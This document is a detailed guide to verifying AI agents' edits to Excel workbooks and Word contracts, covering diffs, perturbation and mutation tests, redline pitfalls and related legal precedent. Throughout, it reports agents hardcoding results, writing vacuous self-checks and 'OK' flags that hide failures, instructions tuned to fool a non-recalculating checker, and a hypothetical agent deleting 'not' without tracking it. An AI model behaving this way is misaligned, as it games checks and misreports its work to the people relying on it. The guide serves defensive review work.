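Validation rules, conditional formats and pivot caches can all mislead a reader. A validation rule limits what people can type into a cell, so if an agent removes one, someone could later enter a growth rate of 5 instead of 5%. A conditional format changes a cell's appearance when a condition is met, such as turning a forecast red when it falls below target. Changing the condition can remove the warning without changing any number. A pivot cache is a saved copy of the data behind a pivot table (an interactive summary), and the table may show old totals until someone refreshes it. Unless a tool has been shown to cover these items, a reviewer should check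 them separately, for example by running a script that lists the rules in each version and comparing the lists.

Git treats an .xlsx file as a single binary object, so on its own it reports only that the file has changed. To show what changed, it needs an add-on such as xltrail, or a program that first converts the workbook to text. The blog post *Diff for Excel* (2012) describes one open-source example, ExcelCompare, a command-line tool that prints the differences between two workbooks as plain text.

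Other open-source tools compare plain tables. *Tabular Diff Format* (Fitzpatrick, 2011) proposes showing the differences in a table, with "+++" beside an inserted row and an arrow between the old and new contents of a changed cell. This format is easy to read and suits lists of customers or prices. But when Excel exports a sheet to a plain table such as a CSV file, it normally writes the displayed results, not the formulas. In the frozen forecast case, the two exports of the Summary sheet would therefore be identical, and the diff would be empty.

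### How to read a long diff

Before opening the diff, the reviewer should write down which changes the request ought to produce. If the agent had only to enter new sales figures, the diff should contain no formula changes at all, and an empty formula list then works as a preservation check (a test that everything outside the requested edit is unchanged). For anything larger, I suggest this order, which puts the changes that can do the most damage first:

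1. Start with changes to the whole workbook, such as sheets that the agent added, deleted or hid, named ranges and macros. Redirecting a name such as GrowthRate leaves no trace in the formula list.
2. Look at every formula that has become a fixed number. There are usually few of them, and each needs a reason.
3. Read the remaining formula changes by pattern, not cell by cell. If 500 cells have the same relative formula before the edit and the same new one after it, the reviewer can judge the change once and then check that it starts and stops in the right rows.
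4. Find each inserted or deleted row and check the totals, averages and lookups that should cover it, including those the diff doesn't list.
5. Compare the changed inputs with their source. If the agent sorted anything, follow a few rows across all their columns to make sure they stayed together.
6. Read the changes in stored values, and look for results that moved without an explanation or stayed the same when they should have moved.
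7. Go back to the list of expected changes and look for any that are missing.

An Enron workbook described in *SpreadCluster* (Xu, Dou and colleagues, 2017) shows why the last step is worth doing. The workbook converted between monthly and daily amounts of stored gas. When somebody reused June's version for July, they changed 30 days to 31 in every formula except the one in E15, which still divided by 30. The amount in that row was zero, so the result was zero either way, and a value diff would not have revealed the error. A formula diff would have shown E15 unchanged in a run of changed cells. The error stayed in later versions until somebody reworked the spreadsheet for September.

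## Testing whether a workbook still calculates correctly

In Enron's gas workbook, typing 310 into the row with the wrong divisor would have made E15 show 10.33 instead of 10. Testing other inputs in this way can catch an error that doesn't affect any current figure. These tests should always run on a copy, so that no test figures end up in the real file.

### Recalculating first

The first step is to recalculate every formula, because the stored values may be out of date. In Excel for Windows, Ctrl+Alt+F9 does this even for formulas that Excel hasn't marked for recalculation. A script that uses openpyxl needs a separate program to calculate the formulas. *Where Does Agent Reliability Come From?* (2026) describes a business system in which Claude Opus 4.6 edits a workbook, a server recalculates it in the free office suite LibreOffice, and a second model compares the results with the request.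 According to the paper, different programs can evaluate the same formula differently. A reviewer should therefore recalculate the original and edited workbooks in the same program, preferably the one the workbook's users have.

Recalculation alone can also reveal faults. In *MBABench-2.0* (Poeltl, Yen and colleagues, 2026), more than 20 agents built financial workbooks from scratch, and some delivered files whose formulas turned into #NAME? errors when recalculated.

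A checker that doesn't recalculate the workbook can encourage hardcoding. *SkillSpec* (2026) reproduces a set of agent instructions that an automatic process revised over several rounds of spreadsheet tasks. The revised instructions require the agent to write the computed value even when the user asks for a formula, because a checker that never recalculates treats a new formula as an empty cell. The instructions in *Skill Transfer* (2026) instead require formulas wherever the workbook should update, and a recalculation afterwards.

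### Changing inputs on purpose

A perturbation test changes an input to check whether the right outputs change by the right amount. The table shows three perturbation tests on the example workbook. The last sales figure is December's, except in the missed row, where it is the late item.

| Test | Correct response | Frozen forecast | Missed row | Wrong rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raise Inputs!B1 to 10% | Forecast becomes 132,000 (140,800 with the late item) | Stays at 126,000 | Becomes 132,000 | Stays at 125,760 |
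| Raise Inputs!B2 to 10% | Nothing moves | Nothing moves | Nothing moves | Forecast becomes 132,000 |
| Add 1,000 to the last sales figure | Total rises by 1,000, forecast by 1,050 | Total rises by 1,000, forecast stays | Neither moves | Total rises by 1,000, forecast by 1,048 |

The first test exposes the frozen forecast and the wrong rate. But the workbook with the missed row gives 132,000, the same as the baseline would, so a tester who forgot to allow for the late item would pass it. The third test exposes all three errors, though the wrong rate puts the result off by only 2. It's therefore best to work out the expected change beforehand and check that the actual change matches it exactly.

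Testers should change one input at a time. If a tester raised both growth rates to 10%, the forecast that uses the wrong rate would still show the right answer. Setting every input to zero has the same weakness. *Spreadsheet Modeling Experiments Using GPTs on Small Problem Statements* (2026) notes that setting all inputs to 0 or 1 can find certain errors but can't verify accuracy.

To test a long total with one set of inputs, a tester can enter 1, 2, 4, 8 and so on in successive rows. With thirteen rows, the total should be 8,191. If the formula leaves out the thirteenth row, the total is 4,095, and the shortfall of 4,096 is the number in that row. This also works if the formula leaves out several rows, because every combination of rows has a different sum.

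In software testing, an oracle is a way of knowing the right answer. Panko thinks the lack of one is probably the most serious problem in testing spreadsheets by running them, because often only another spreadsheet could do the calculation. Perturbation tests partly avoid this problem because the tester needs to know only how the forecast should respond, not its correct value. *Metamorphic Testing* (2020) describes the general method, which derives further tests from the inputs and output of a test that apparently succeeded.

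A tester can also use an approved version of the workbook as a baseline, entering the same inputs in both versions and comparing every result that the edit shouldn't affect. Programmers call this regression testing, and Panko considers it attractive for spreadsheets despite doubting other tests of this kind.

Neither method catches a rule that is wrong in both versions. If the growth rate should apply only to repeat customers, the baseline and the edited workbook will produce the same wrong forecast for any given input. A new calculation can also respond correctly to its inputs but calculate the wrong quantity. In one of Poeltl and colleagues' tasks, agents compared a gross profit that included other operating income with a budget figure that excluded it.

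### Choosing inputs that reach every path

An IF formula uses only one of its branches at a time, so a test may never touch the other. Abraham and Erwig, in *Mutation Operators for Spreadsheets*, work through a small example:

- A1 holds the number 10.
- A2 holds =IF(A1>15,20,30).
- A3 holds =IF(A2>25,A2+10,A2+20).

A2 has two possible results and A3 has two branches, but only two of the four combinations can occur, because A3 always takes its second branch when A2 is 20 and its first when A2 is 30. Entering 16 and then 14 in A1 covers both. AutoTest, a program by Abraham and Erwig, finds such inputs by solving the conditions along each path.

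Covering every path isn't always enough. In this example A3 is 40 both times, because 20 + 20 and 30 + 10 are equal. If an agent replaced the formula in A2 with 30, a tester who watched only A3 would see nothing wrong. Testing with 14 and 16 also can't distinguish "more than 15" from "15 or more" as the condition in A2. For an important output, the tester should trace the formulas back to the inputs, test each condition below, at and above its limit, and check the intermediate cells.

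The number of combinations soon becomes too large to test them all. Panko recommends choosing one value to represent each range of values that should behave alike. For a lookup table, a few values from the middle, one at the end and one beyond it may be enough. He also warns that people tend to choose values that will confirm the workbook is right, so testers should include some that might break it, such as negative numbers or text.

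Testing large changes to inputs is particularly important for workbooks that agents have built. In one task, Poeltl and colleagues asked agents for a company model that ran daily for ten years. Claude Fable 5.1, working in Anthropic's Claude Cowork, was the only agent to answer all 130 questions about the results correctly. But it had hard-coded the dates and the ten-year horizon, and its model broke when key inputs changed substantially.

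An agent can also get the right answer by luck. *MBABench* (Yen, Poeltl and colleagues, 2026) describes a Claude agent that added up the wrong run of quarters but still got the expected number because the quarterly figures were so similar. Changing one quarter's figure by a large amount would have exposed the error.

### Control totals and built-in checks

A control total is a sum from outside the workbook that is compared with the workbook's own sum. If the accounting system shows sales of 128,000 and the workbook shows 120,000, the difference makes it obvious that the workbook's sum missed a row. A balance check compares two figures that must agree by rule, such as total debits and total credits. Neither check catches a forecast formula that has been replaced with a fixed number while that number still matches what the formula would return.

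Roy, van Deursen and Hermans (2018), in *On the Effectiveness of Automatically Inferred Invariants in Detecting Regression Faults*, measured how many faults such checks find. They used a program to infer rules from the data in eight worksheets, for example that a price is never below 1.51, and turned the rules into check formulas. They then planted 166 faults in the cells the checks covered, and the checks caught 54. The detection rate averaged 37% per sheet and ranged from 0% to 88%.

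The checks did best on a sheet where all the values in a column were identical, so any change broke a rule. They did worst on a sheet where cells could hold only 0 or 1 and the faults swapped one for the other. They did poorly on hardcoding because it leaves the value unchanged. They also missed most of the shortened ranges because the rules set only a minimum for many totals. A person who knows the business could probably write better rules, but the study didn't test that.

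Agents often write checks that prove very little. GPT-6 Astra in Codex, the top-ranked agent in Poeltl and colleagues' benchmark, set each forecast to the average of the past five years and then checked that it lay between the lowest and highest values from those years, which is true of any average.

Dozens of workbooks in the same benchmark had an overall flag that could show "OK" while some checks were broken. In one workbook by Grok 4.6, the flag counted the cells containing "FAIL" and showed "OK" if there were none. A broken check contains #VALUE! instead of "FAIL", so the flag didn't count it. It's safer to count the passes and show "OK" only if all 24 checks pass. A reviewer can also break something on purpose and see whether the flag changes.

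### Preservation checks written as code

*DUET* (2026) gives agents rules that are easy to turn into preservation checks: confine edits to the intended cells, keep formulas as formulas when moving or sorting data, and treat any other change as a defect even if the requested change is correct. For the request to add a late item of 8,000, a script could work like this:

1. Recalculate copies of the baseline and the new version in the same program.
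2. List the permitted changes, which are one new row on the Sales sheet, a total that includes it, and new results for the total and the forecast.
3. Pair the old row 14 with the new row 15, and adjust the old formulas for the inserted row.
4. Compare the formula or typed value in every other cell, and report any difference.
5. Report any cell, including the permitted ones, where a formula has become a number.
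6. Add up the typed sales figures in the script and check that the workbook's total matches, at 128,000.
7. Set Inputs!B1 to 10%, recalculate, and check that the forecast is 140,800.

Step 4 catches the frozen forecast and the wrong rate, and step 6 catches the missed row. Step 5 is needed because an agent could type 128,000 over the total, and the workbook would still pass steps 6 and 7.

Strict comparison also produces false alarms. *RubricCraft* (2026) describes a task that required an agent to fix a workbook thoroughly, including any hardcoded values. The agent replaced a fixed interest rate with a reference to the debt schedule. Both versions gave 0.053, but the check failed the edit because the reference file still had the constant. When a request allows several solutions, the permitted changes should specify how a cell must behave rather than its exact contents.

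An all-or-nothing result can also be uninformative. In *The Last Mile Is the File*, Wu and Wu (2026) listed the required updates and protected content for 170 Office editing tasks. Across 510 results from three agents, 92–100% of the files were valid, but none met every condition. A script is more useful to a reviewer if it reports which conditions failed instead of giving a single verdict.

### Formulas that break the pattern

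A static analyser examines a workbook's formulas without running them on new inputs. Many flag formulas that differ from their neighbours. Some flag "smells", or signs of poor design, such as a very long formula. A smell may or may not be an error.

ExceLint, an Excel add-in that Barowy, Berger and Zorn (2018), in *ExceLint*, describe, takes the distances used in relative notation and adds them together for each formula. For =SUM(C5:C9) in C10, the references are five, four, three, two and one rows up, so the result is −15 rows and 0 columns. A copy of the formula in D10 gives the same result. ExceLint divides the sheet into rectangles of cells with matching results and measures how fragmented the layout is, using normalised entropy:

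η = −Σ pᵢ log pᵢ / log n

Here pᵢ is the share of cells in rectangle i, and n is the number of cells. A column of ten matching formulas has an η of 0. If the last formula differs, η is 0.14, and if the two halves have different formulas, it is 0.30. ExceLint looks for changes that would make the layout simpler and favours those that reduce η only a little, because one odd formula is probably a mistake, while half a column is more likely to be different on purpose.

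A formula that differs from its neighbors may be the correct one. When Barowy and colleagues ran ExceLint on Reinhart and Rogoff's spreadsheet, it found the range that left out five countries. But it marked the four correct formulas as suspect, because the sixteen wrong ones outnumbered them. A reviewer who sees both groups can quickly tell which is wrong. If all twenty had been wrong in the same way, ExceLint would have found nothing.

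The researchers tested ExceLint and an earlier tool, CUSTODES, on 70 real spreadsheets. Precision is the share of alarms that are real errors, and recall is the detection rate.

| Measure | ExceLint | CUSTODES |
|---|---|---|
| Correct alarms | 89 | 52 |
| False alarms | 223 | 1,816 |
| Precision over all alarms | 29% | 3% |
| Average precision per workbook | 64.1% | 20.3% |
| Average recall per workbook | 62.1% | 61.2% |

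Barowy and colleagues emphasise the averages per workbook, which count a workbook with no alarms as 100% precise. ExceLint raised no alarms in 33 of the 70 workbooks, including 11 that contained errors. Of all its alarms, about two in seven were right. The recall is probably too high, because the researchers used ExceLint's own colour display to find the errors.

CUSTODES may be more useful for checking agents' edits than its 3% suggests. Barowy and colleagues believe it is tuned mainly to find constants in place of formulas, which they didn't count as errors because they rarely made the current result wrong. A reviewer looking for frozen forecasts wants those alarms. Smell detectors can still waste a lot of time. *On the Refinement of Spreadsheet Smells by means of Structure Information* (2018) cites an evaluation in which 56 of 58 alarms for one smell were false.

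Neither approach would help much with the example workbook. Its only two formulas are on different sheets, so neither formula has a neighbouring one to compare it with.

### People against auditing programs

Aurigemma and Panko compared people with two auditing programs in *The Detection of Human Spreadsheet Errors by Humans versus Inspection (Auditing) Software*. They used 44 income forecasts that students had built from a written description. The forecasts had 97 natural errors in total. Each inspector checked one forecast without knowing whether it contained any errors. Together the inspectors found 54 of the 97, or 56%.

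The programs were Excel's built-in Error Check and a commercial tool called Spreadsheet Professional. Five students with more spreadsheet training ran both on the same files. They already knew where the errors were, and only had to record whether each program had flagged each one in a way that might be even slightly useful. With 97 errors, five students and two programs, there were 970 chances to record a useful flag. The students recorded five (0.5%), all from one student.

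The figure of 970 exaggerates the programs' failure, because running the same program on the same file five times doesn't give it five separate chances. On the most generous count, the programs flagged 5 of the 97 errors, or about 5%, which is still far less than people found.

Aurigemma and Panko classed 84% of the errors as planning errors, in which the student had the wrong calculation in mind before typing anything. These gave the programs little to detect, because a correctly typed formula for the wrong calculation may not look unusual. People found 48% of the planning errors and 69% of the slips in carrying out a plan.

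The study is limited because the spreadsheets were small student exercises and the researchers didn't test the maps that some auditing tools draw to show where formulas follow the same pattern. The paper also gives the number of human inspectors as 44 in one place and 33 in another.

Other studies gave much better results for software. In 2001, Nixon and O'Hara tested tools on a company's spreadsheet containing 17 planted errors, and the two best scored 84% and 80%. But Nixon had planted the errors himself, and he also ran most of the tools and judged their output. In Powell, Baker and Lawson's audit of 50 working spreadsheets, maps accounted for 43% of the errors found and Spreadsheet Professional's tests for 35%, while human inspection of the remaining formulas added only 17.8%. These percentages exclude errors that nobody found. The inspectors had little time and hadn't spoken to the people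 who built the spreadsheets, so they may have missed many planning errors.

The results conflict less than they appear to. Software does well when an error breaks a pattern in a large workbook full of copied formulas, and badly when the workbook's author misunderstood the problem. ExceLint's 62% is a favourable result, because Barowy and colleagues counted only formulas that were unambiguously wrong and left out thousands of suspicious cells they couldn't judge without the workbook's author.

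### Whether agents' errors are easier to detect

If there is a baseline version to compare against, hardcoding is easier to detect than a human logic error, because a formula diff lists every formula that has been replaced by a number.

Testing is harder without a baseline. Yen and colleagues describe an agent that filled the output columns of a trading simulation, more than 1,000 rows long, with correct numbers but no formulas. An analyser that compares neighbouring cells would find only a uniform block of data. A reviewer might still wonder why a column of results contains no formulas, and could change one input to check whether the results update. None of these studies ran a static analyser on agents' edits, so its detection rate on such edits is unknown.

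Agents' other errors may be getting harder for software to find. In Poeltl and colleagues' benchmark, the stronger agents were Claude and GPT. Of their workbooks with wrong answers, 85% failed because the agent misread the instructions or lacked professional judgement, and 13% because of mistakes in building or delivering the model. For the weaker agents, the figures were 52% and 47%. The stronger agents' 85% is close to the students' 84% for planning errors, although the categories differ. These agents were building workbooks, not editing them, but if editing follows the same trend, better agents will leave fewer of the errors that static analysers detect.

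### Testing the tests

A set of tests that finds nothing may mean that the workbook is sound or that the tests are weak. Mutation testing helps to tell which, by planting one small fault in each of many copies of the workbook, called mutants, and counting how many the tests catch:

mutation score = mutants caught ÷ mutants that could be caught × 100%

The second number leaves out mutants that give the same results as the original for every input. In the earlier IF example, replacing A3 with 40 makes no difference because A3 is 40 whatever A1 contains.

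Abraham and Erwig's list of faults includes replacing a formula with its current result, shortening a range at one end, and moving a reference to a neighbouring cell. In the baseline workbook, these could produce a forecast fixed at 126,000, a total that leaves out December, and a forecast that uses last year's rate. A test that only checks for 126,000 with the current inputs catches the last two, for a score of 67%. Adding the test with Inputs!B1 at 10% also catches the fixed forecast, raising the score to 100%.

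Even so, those two tests wouldn't catch the missed row, because it gives the same results as the baseline, 126,000 and 132,000. Abraham and Erwig acknowledge that their list doesn't cover errors caused by inserting or deleting rows. Anyone testing agents' edits should add mutants with these errors, along with a test that puts a number in the new row and checks that the total changes.

More tests don't necessarily give a better score. On one of Abraham and Erwig's spreadsheets, 14 tests scored as well as 29. When Abraham and Erwig planted two faults at a time instead of one, the tests scored about as well or better, so planting one at a time is usually enough.

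The same method works for preservation scripts. When Jiang and colleagues planted 36 preservation errors, their verifiers caught 34. But small trials leave considerable uncertainty. A script that catches all 20 planted faults could still miss about 14% of similar ones, because a script with that miss rate would catch all 20 about 5% of the time (0.86^20 ≈ 0.05).

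## Comparing two versions of a contract

A contract has no formulas to recalculate, so a reviewer can't test it by changing an input and watching the result. The reviewer has to find the changed words and then work out their effect. Word has two kinds of markup for showing changes, which look almost the same on the page. It records tracked changes during editing, but only if tracking is on. It generates a comparison redline afterwards from two files, so the redline also shows untracked edits. Legal Office Guru's *Compare vs. Combine* recommends a comparison when a document comes back revised but has no markup.

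A draft can also contain both tracked and untracked edits. When someone turns tracking off, Word stops marking new changes but keeps the existing marks, according to Princeton Theological Seminary's *Tracked Changes*. An agent could track forty edits, then turn tracking off and delete a "not", and the draft would still look fully marked up.

### How a .docx file stores an edit

Inside a .docx file, Word divides each paragraph into runs, which are stretches of text with the same formatting. When someone inserts words with tracking on, Word puts the new runs inside an XML element called w:ins. It puts deleted runs inside a w:del element and relabels their text as deleted. The format has no element for a replacement, so changing "shall" to "may" produces a separate deletion and insertion next to each other.

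A moved passage appears twice in the file, inside w:moveFrom at its old position and w:moveTo at its new one, with a shared name linking the two. Word doesn't detect every move, and it stores the ones it misses as an ordinary deletion and insertion. Accepting a change keeps the inserted text and discards the deleted text, while rejecting it does the opposite. The file therefore holds enough information to rebuild the earlier wording, but only for tracked edits.

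Track Changes is a setting that the file stores as a flag. Word records edits as tracked changes when the flag is on, but a script can bypass it by editing the XML directly or by replacing a run's text through a library such as python-docx. Such a script can remove a "not" without leaving a w:del element, even if tracking is on. To leave markup, the code has to write the w:ins and w:del elements itself, and it can put any author and date in them, so the name beside a tracked change is weak evidence of who made it.

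Scripts can also misread a contract that has pending tracked changes. python-docx normally leaves both tracked insertions and tracked deletions out of a paragraph's text. If somebody has replaced "prior to" with "before", an agent reading the contract this way sees neither phrase. It's safest to accept or reject all pending changes before giving the file to an agent, and keep that clean copy as the baseline.

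### What the markup can leave out

A page that looks clean may still contain tracked changes. According to Microsoft's *Track changes in Word*, the No Markup view shows the document with the changes incorporated, and the Original view shows it without them. Both views leave the changes in the file until someone accepts or rejects them. Users can also hide some types of revision. Before concluding that an agent tracked nothing, a reviewer should select All Markup and turn on every type of revision.

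Some text changes without anyone editing it. Word updates some fields automatically, and Wyatt warns in *Stopping Automatic Changes from Being Tracked* that this can confuse what Track Changes shows. A live cross-reference is a field, so its number may change this way. Automatic clause numbers cause the opposite problem, because Word can renumber clauses without marking any of them as edited.

A comparison can also leave things out. Microsoft's *Application.CompareDocuments Method (Word)* lists what a script can make Word skip: formatting, case, white space, tables, headers and footers, footnotes and endnotes, text boxes, fields and comments. By default, Word compares all of these and marks differences by whole words. Skipping any of them can hide a change of meaning, because prices are often in tables and exceptions are sometimes in footnotes. Ignoring case would hide a change from "Fees"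 to "fees", which could take the word outside its definition. A reviewer usually can't tell which options were used for someone else's redline, so it's better to make a new one from the baseline.

### The reject-all test

If an agent tracked all its edits, rejecting every tracked change should restore the baseline. This gives a simple test of whether the markup is complete:

1. Copy the agent's version and reject every tracked change in the copy.
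2. Run Word's Compare with the baseline as the original document and the copy as the revised one, leaving every option on.
3. Treat any difference as an untracked edit until something else explains it.

To find untracked edits, a reviewer has to reject the tracked changes before comparing the agent's file with the baseline. Microsoft's *Compare document differences using the legal blackline option* explains that if either document has tracked changes, Word offers to accept them and then compares the results. Skipping the rejection therefore produces a single redline that mixes tracked and untracked edits. That redline is the right one to read for meaning, but it doesn't show which edits were untracked. A script can also suppress Word's warnings, so the person who runs it may not realise that Word accepted the tracked changes.

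The test gives false alarms if the baseline already had pending changes, because rejecting all changes undoes those as well. Updated fields can also show up as differences. If the agent's software has rewritten formatting throughout the document, a second comparison that ignores formatting makes wording changes easier to see. An agent that tracks its edits and then accepts them will correctly fail the test, because accepting them removes the markup.

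The table applies the test to the four edits to the example contract, assuming that the agent tracked every edit except the deletion of "not". The last column shows what a comparison redline against the baseline would mark.

| Edit | After rejecting all changes | Result | Comparison redline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Narrowed definition | Clause 1 has its old wording | Pass | New wording in clause 1, nothing in 9.2 |
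| Stale cross-reference | The insurance clause is gone and the cap is 9.2 again | Pass | New clause 9, nothing in 6.3 |
| Softened duty | "Shall" is back and the forty minor edits are undone | Pass | "Shall" becomes "may", among forty minor edits |
| Untracked deletion | "May assign" where the baseline has "may not assign" | Fail | "Not" deleted |

Only the untracked deletion fails. An untracked comma would fail too. The narrowed definition passes because the agent tracked it, even though it cuts the liability cap by three quarters. No markup can show the stale cross-reference, because the error is in a sentence that nobody edited. A pass therefore means that the markup is complete, and the reviewer still has to check what the marked edits do.

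### Why redlines split and merge changes

Many text comparison programs look for the longest sequence of words that both versions share and mark everything else as changed, much as spreadsheet tools do with rows. *Making Revisions Understandable* (Lan, Zhang and Dragut, 2026), a survey of research on text revision, describes such methods as efficient but limited to the surface of the text. They often lump different edits together and can miss paraphrases and moved passages.

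A word-level redline can make one change look like two, as it does with the narrowed definition of "Fees". The baseline defines "Fees" as "all sums payable under the agreement", and the new version defines them as "the sums payable under the relevant statement of work". Because both versions contain "sums payable under the", the redline shows two separate replacements, "all" with "the" and "agreement" with "relevant statement of work". Neither looks related to liability.

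Redlines are more confusing when an agent rewrites a sentence. Suppose it changes "The Supplier shall report any security breach within 24 hours" to "Any security breach may be reported by the Supplier within 24 hours". The longest sequence of words the two versions share is "security breach within 24 hours", so the redline replaces "The Supplier shall report any" with "Any" and inserts "may be reported by the Supplier" after "breach". The deleted "shall" and the inserted "may" are in different places, and the loss of the duty is mixed up with a change of word order. A reader could easily mistake the whole edit for a change of style.

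If a program treats a moved clause as a deletion and an insertion, it marks every word at the new position as new, so a change from "shall" to "may" within the clause isn't marked separately. The reviewer can find such changes by copying the old and new versions of the clause into separate documents and comparing those.

Comparing contracts character by character makes changes to short operative words harder to read. "Shall" and "may" share only the letter "a", so a character-level redline might keep the "a" and mark the letters on either side of it, while a word-level redline shows both words whole.

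Lan and colleagues divide the comparison of two texts into three stages: splitting each version into units, matching the units, and finding the differences within each matched pair. Mistakes at an early stage carry through to the later ones, so if an agent has heavily reorganised a contract, a reviewer should pair the clauses by subject before comparing their wording. Newer methods match passages by meaning, which helps with paraphrases, and some systems use AI models to identify clauses whose effect has changed.

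### Reading for a change of meaning

A redline shows where the words changed, but the effect may be in another clause. The following procedure produces a list of clauses to read that covers both:

1. List every changed definition, then search for each clause, schedule and other definition that uses the term.
2. Follow every cross-reference, including those in unchanged sentences, to the clause that now has that number.
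3. List every changed number, date, party and negation, every switch between "and" and "or", and every switch between "shall" and "may".
4. Read each affected clause from beginning to end with the changes accepted, next to its baseline version.

For the narrowed definition, searching for "Fees" leads from clause 1 to the liability cap in clause 9.2, which the edit reduces from 1,200,000 to 300,000. If one project fails and costs the customer an amount L, the edit reduces what the customer can recover by:

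min(L, 1,200,000) − min(L, 300,000)

For a loss of 900,000, the difference is 900,000 − 300,000, so the customer is 600,000 worse off. For any loss up to 300,000, the difference is zero, so the parties could settle small claims for years without noticing the edit. For a loss of 1,200,000 or more, the difference reaches its maximum of 900,000, the full reduction in the cap.

The search may also turn up unintended effects. If another clause let the supplier charge 10% of the Fees for early termination, the same edit could cut that charge from 120,000 to 30,000. The new wording is also unclear in some cases. A security breach that affects all four projects has no single "relevant statement of work", so the parties could disagree about which cap applies.

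*Hennig v. Ahearn* (Deininger, 1999), a Wisconsin appeal, concerned a very similar edit. Douglas Hennig was to receive a percentage of the "net equity realized" when his employer sold the company he ran. The two sides exchanged drafts with their changes highlighted. Before delivering the final version, the employer's president, Lance Ahearn, added nine words to the definition without pointing them out. The added words let the company subtract more from the sale price. The percentages stayed the same, but Hennig's payment was $86,880 instead of the $303,979 he expected. Hennig and his lawyer had both checked the final version only for the changes they had asked for. A reviewer who checks only whether an agent carried out its instructions could miss an edit in the same way.

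Writing the target clause's subject beside each cross-reference makes wrong references easier to spot. In the baseline, clause 6.3 refers to "9.2, limit of liability". After the agent inserts the insurance clause, clause 6.3 refers to "9.2, insurance cover", which is obviously wrong. References from other documents need the same check. A statement of work may cite clauses of the main agreement by number, and comparing two versions of the main agreement won't show that those citations are out of date.

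The third step catches the softened duty. Only one of the agent's forty-one tracked changes replaces "shall" with "may", and a list of operative words distinguishes it from the changes to commas and capitals. A switch between "and" and "or" can matter just as much. If a supplier may terminate when the customer "is insolvent and fails to pay", replacing "and" with "or" lets the supplier terminate after either event instead of only after both.

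As a quick check, a script can count the operative words in each version. The softened duty lowers the count of "shall" by one and raises the count of "may" by one, and the untracked deletion lowers the count of "not" by one. The script should count clause by clause, because totals for the whole contract can hide changes that cancel out, such as a "not" deleted from one clause and another added elsewhere.

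For the last step, the reviewer can read the new text in Word's No Markup view, which doesn't alter the file. Crossed-out words make it hard to follow a sentence as the other party will read it. In the softened duty, for example, the supplier may report a breach within 24 hours. A deadline is odd for something optional, and a reviewer is more likely to notice that when the whole sentence is visible without markup.

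### Mapping how clauses depend on each other

A dependency graph records which parts of a document rely on which others. In the example contract, clause 9.2 uses a term that clause 1 defines, and clause 6.3 refers to clause 9.2. An edit to clause 1 affects 9.2 directly and 6.3 indirectly, so all three belong on the reading list.

*LEDGER* (Wang, Garg and colleagues, 2026) builds a graph of this kind for editing agents. A language model finds explicit references, such as "Figure 2", and prerequisites, which are passages that another passage needs to make sense. The graph also records which section contains each passage and which passages cover related topics. When someone requests an edit, the system gives the agent the target passage, the passages it relies on and those that rely on it, up to a length limit. After the edit, the system checks the references and flags passages that depend on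 changed terms.

Wang and colleagues tested the system on 1,900 edits with six models. Its consistency score, which covers references, terminology and structure, averaged 76%, compared with 56% when the agent received the whole document. Without dependency tracking, the score was 62%. The scores came from fixed rules rather than a language model, and the rules agreed with human judges 94% of the time on the 200 cases that both scored.

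The score was 86% when the agent changed something that other passages cited, but only 54% when it moved or renumbered sections. Inserting a clause into a contract also renumbers the clauses after it, so the low score is a reason to check references with particular care after an agent inserts or moves anything. The test used many types of document, so the results may not carry over to contracts.

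One weakness of the system in contract review would be that its reference check looks only for references whose target no longer exists. After the insertion, clause 9.2 still exists but is now about insurance, so such a check would miss the stale cross-reference to it. A stricter check would first match the clauses of the two versions by their text, then require each reference in the new version to point to the counterpart of its original target. The liability cap has moved from 9.2 to 10.2, so a script can report that clause 6.3 still refers to 9.2.

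The system also looks for prerequisites mostly among five to ten nearby passages, to avoid comparing every pair. But in a contract, a definition may be twenty pages from the clause that uses it. Defined terms are capitalized and clause numbers follow a pattern, so an ordinary text search can find most of these links without a language model. It will miss vaguer references, such as "the limit stated above".

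A graph saves less time when the edit changes a very common term. Nearly every clause in a services agreement may mention the "Services" or the "Customer", so changing either definition means rereading almost the whole contract.

### When an unmarked edit reaches the other party

If a draft with an unmarked edit goes to the other side, the legal position may depend on who knew about the edit and when. The rulings and opinions below are all American, and none involves an edit by AI, but they are still useful because they deal with unmarked edits made by people.

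California's Formal Opinion 2013-189 comes closest to the case of an agent that fails to track a change. The public-comment draft, the State Bar of California's *Formal Opinion Interim No. 11-0002*, describes a hypothetical 50-page agreement to sell a company for $5 million. A section near the front allocates $2 million of the price to the seller's promise not to compete. A section near the back limits the buyer's remedy, if the seller breaks that promise, to a refund of the allocated amount. The seller's lawyer deliberately cuts the allocation to $1, which makes the promise almost worthless, then sends a redline that by accident does not show the change. The lawyer discovers the defect and tells the client, who wants to keep quiet.

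The committee concluded in that draft that a lawyer who discovers the defect in the redline and stays silent commits deceit, active concealment and possibly fraud. The accidental defect was not itself a violation. A lawyer whose client insists on silence may have to consider withdrawing.

In the other version of the facts, the buyer's own lawyer makes the $1 mistake. The seller's lawyer, who notices the mistake but did nothing to cause it, has no duty to point it out. Bloomberg Law's *Attorney Need Not Alert Opposing Counsel To Error* (2013) reported that the final opinion reached the same conclusion. So if the customer's agent mistakenly narrowed the definition of "Fees", the supplier's lawyer might be free to say nothing. The draft doesn't address mistakes in writing down terms the parties have already agreed, but it cites an American Bar Association opinion that requires a lawyer to reveal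 the omission of an agreed term and a Maryland opinion that doesn't.

Illinois takes a similar view of undisclosed changes. In the Illinois State Bar Association's *Failure to disclose material alteration of document by lawyer* (1996), a lawyer received a general release for a client to sign, had it retyped to cover only one claim, and returned it without comment. The committee saw nothing wrong with narrowing the release but thought the lawyer had a duty to disclose the change. Both states' opinions are advisory and don't bind courts. California's also predates November 2018, and the State Bar of California notes that such opinions cite the professional rules in force at the time.

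People who sign a contract are generally bound by it even if they haven't read it. The main exception is when the other side tricked them into not reading it. In *Hand v. Dayton-Hudson* (Contie, 1985), a company dismissed John Hand, a lawyer, and offered him $38,000 to give up all claims against it. Hand retyped the release on the same model of typewriter, with the same headings and paragraphs, but added an exception for age discrimination and breach of contract. The company's representative signed it without noticing the change. When Hand sued on those two claims, the federal appeals court held that he had committed fraud by not disclosing the changes. It excused the company's failure to read the document and enforced the release as originally worded. A second judge agreed there had been fraud but doubted whether Michigan law allowed the court to rewrite the release.

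The Virginia case involved a human agent. In *Whalen v. Rutherford*, Chief Judge Conrad (2013) recounts the evidence in the light most favourable to Jacqueline Whalen. In that account, she wanted one paragraph removed from an agreement under which James Rutherford would pay the mortgage on her farm, and she approved the rest. The next version required her to make the payments and Rutherford to reimburse her. His employee phoned late in the afternoon, told her "the changes" had been made, and urged her to sign the last page before the lawyer's office closed. Nobody showed her the other pages.

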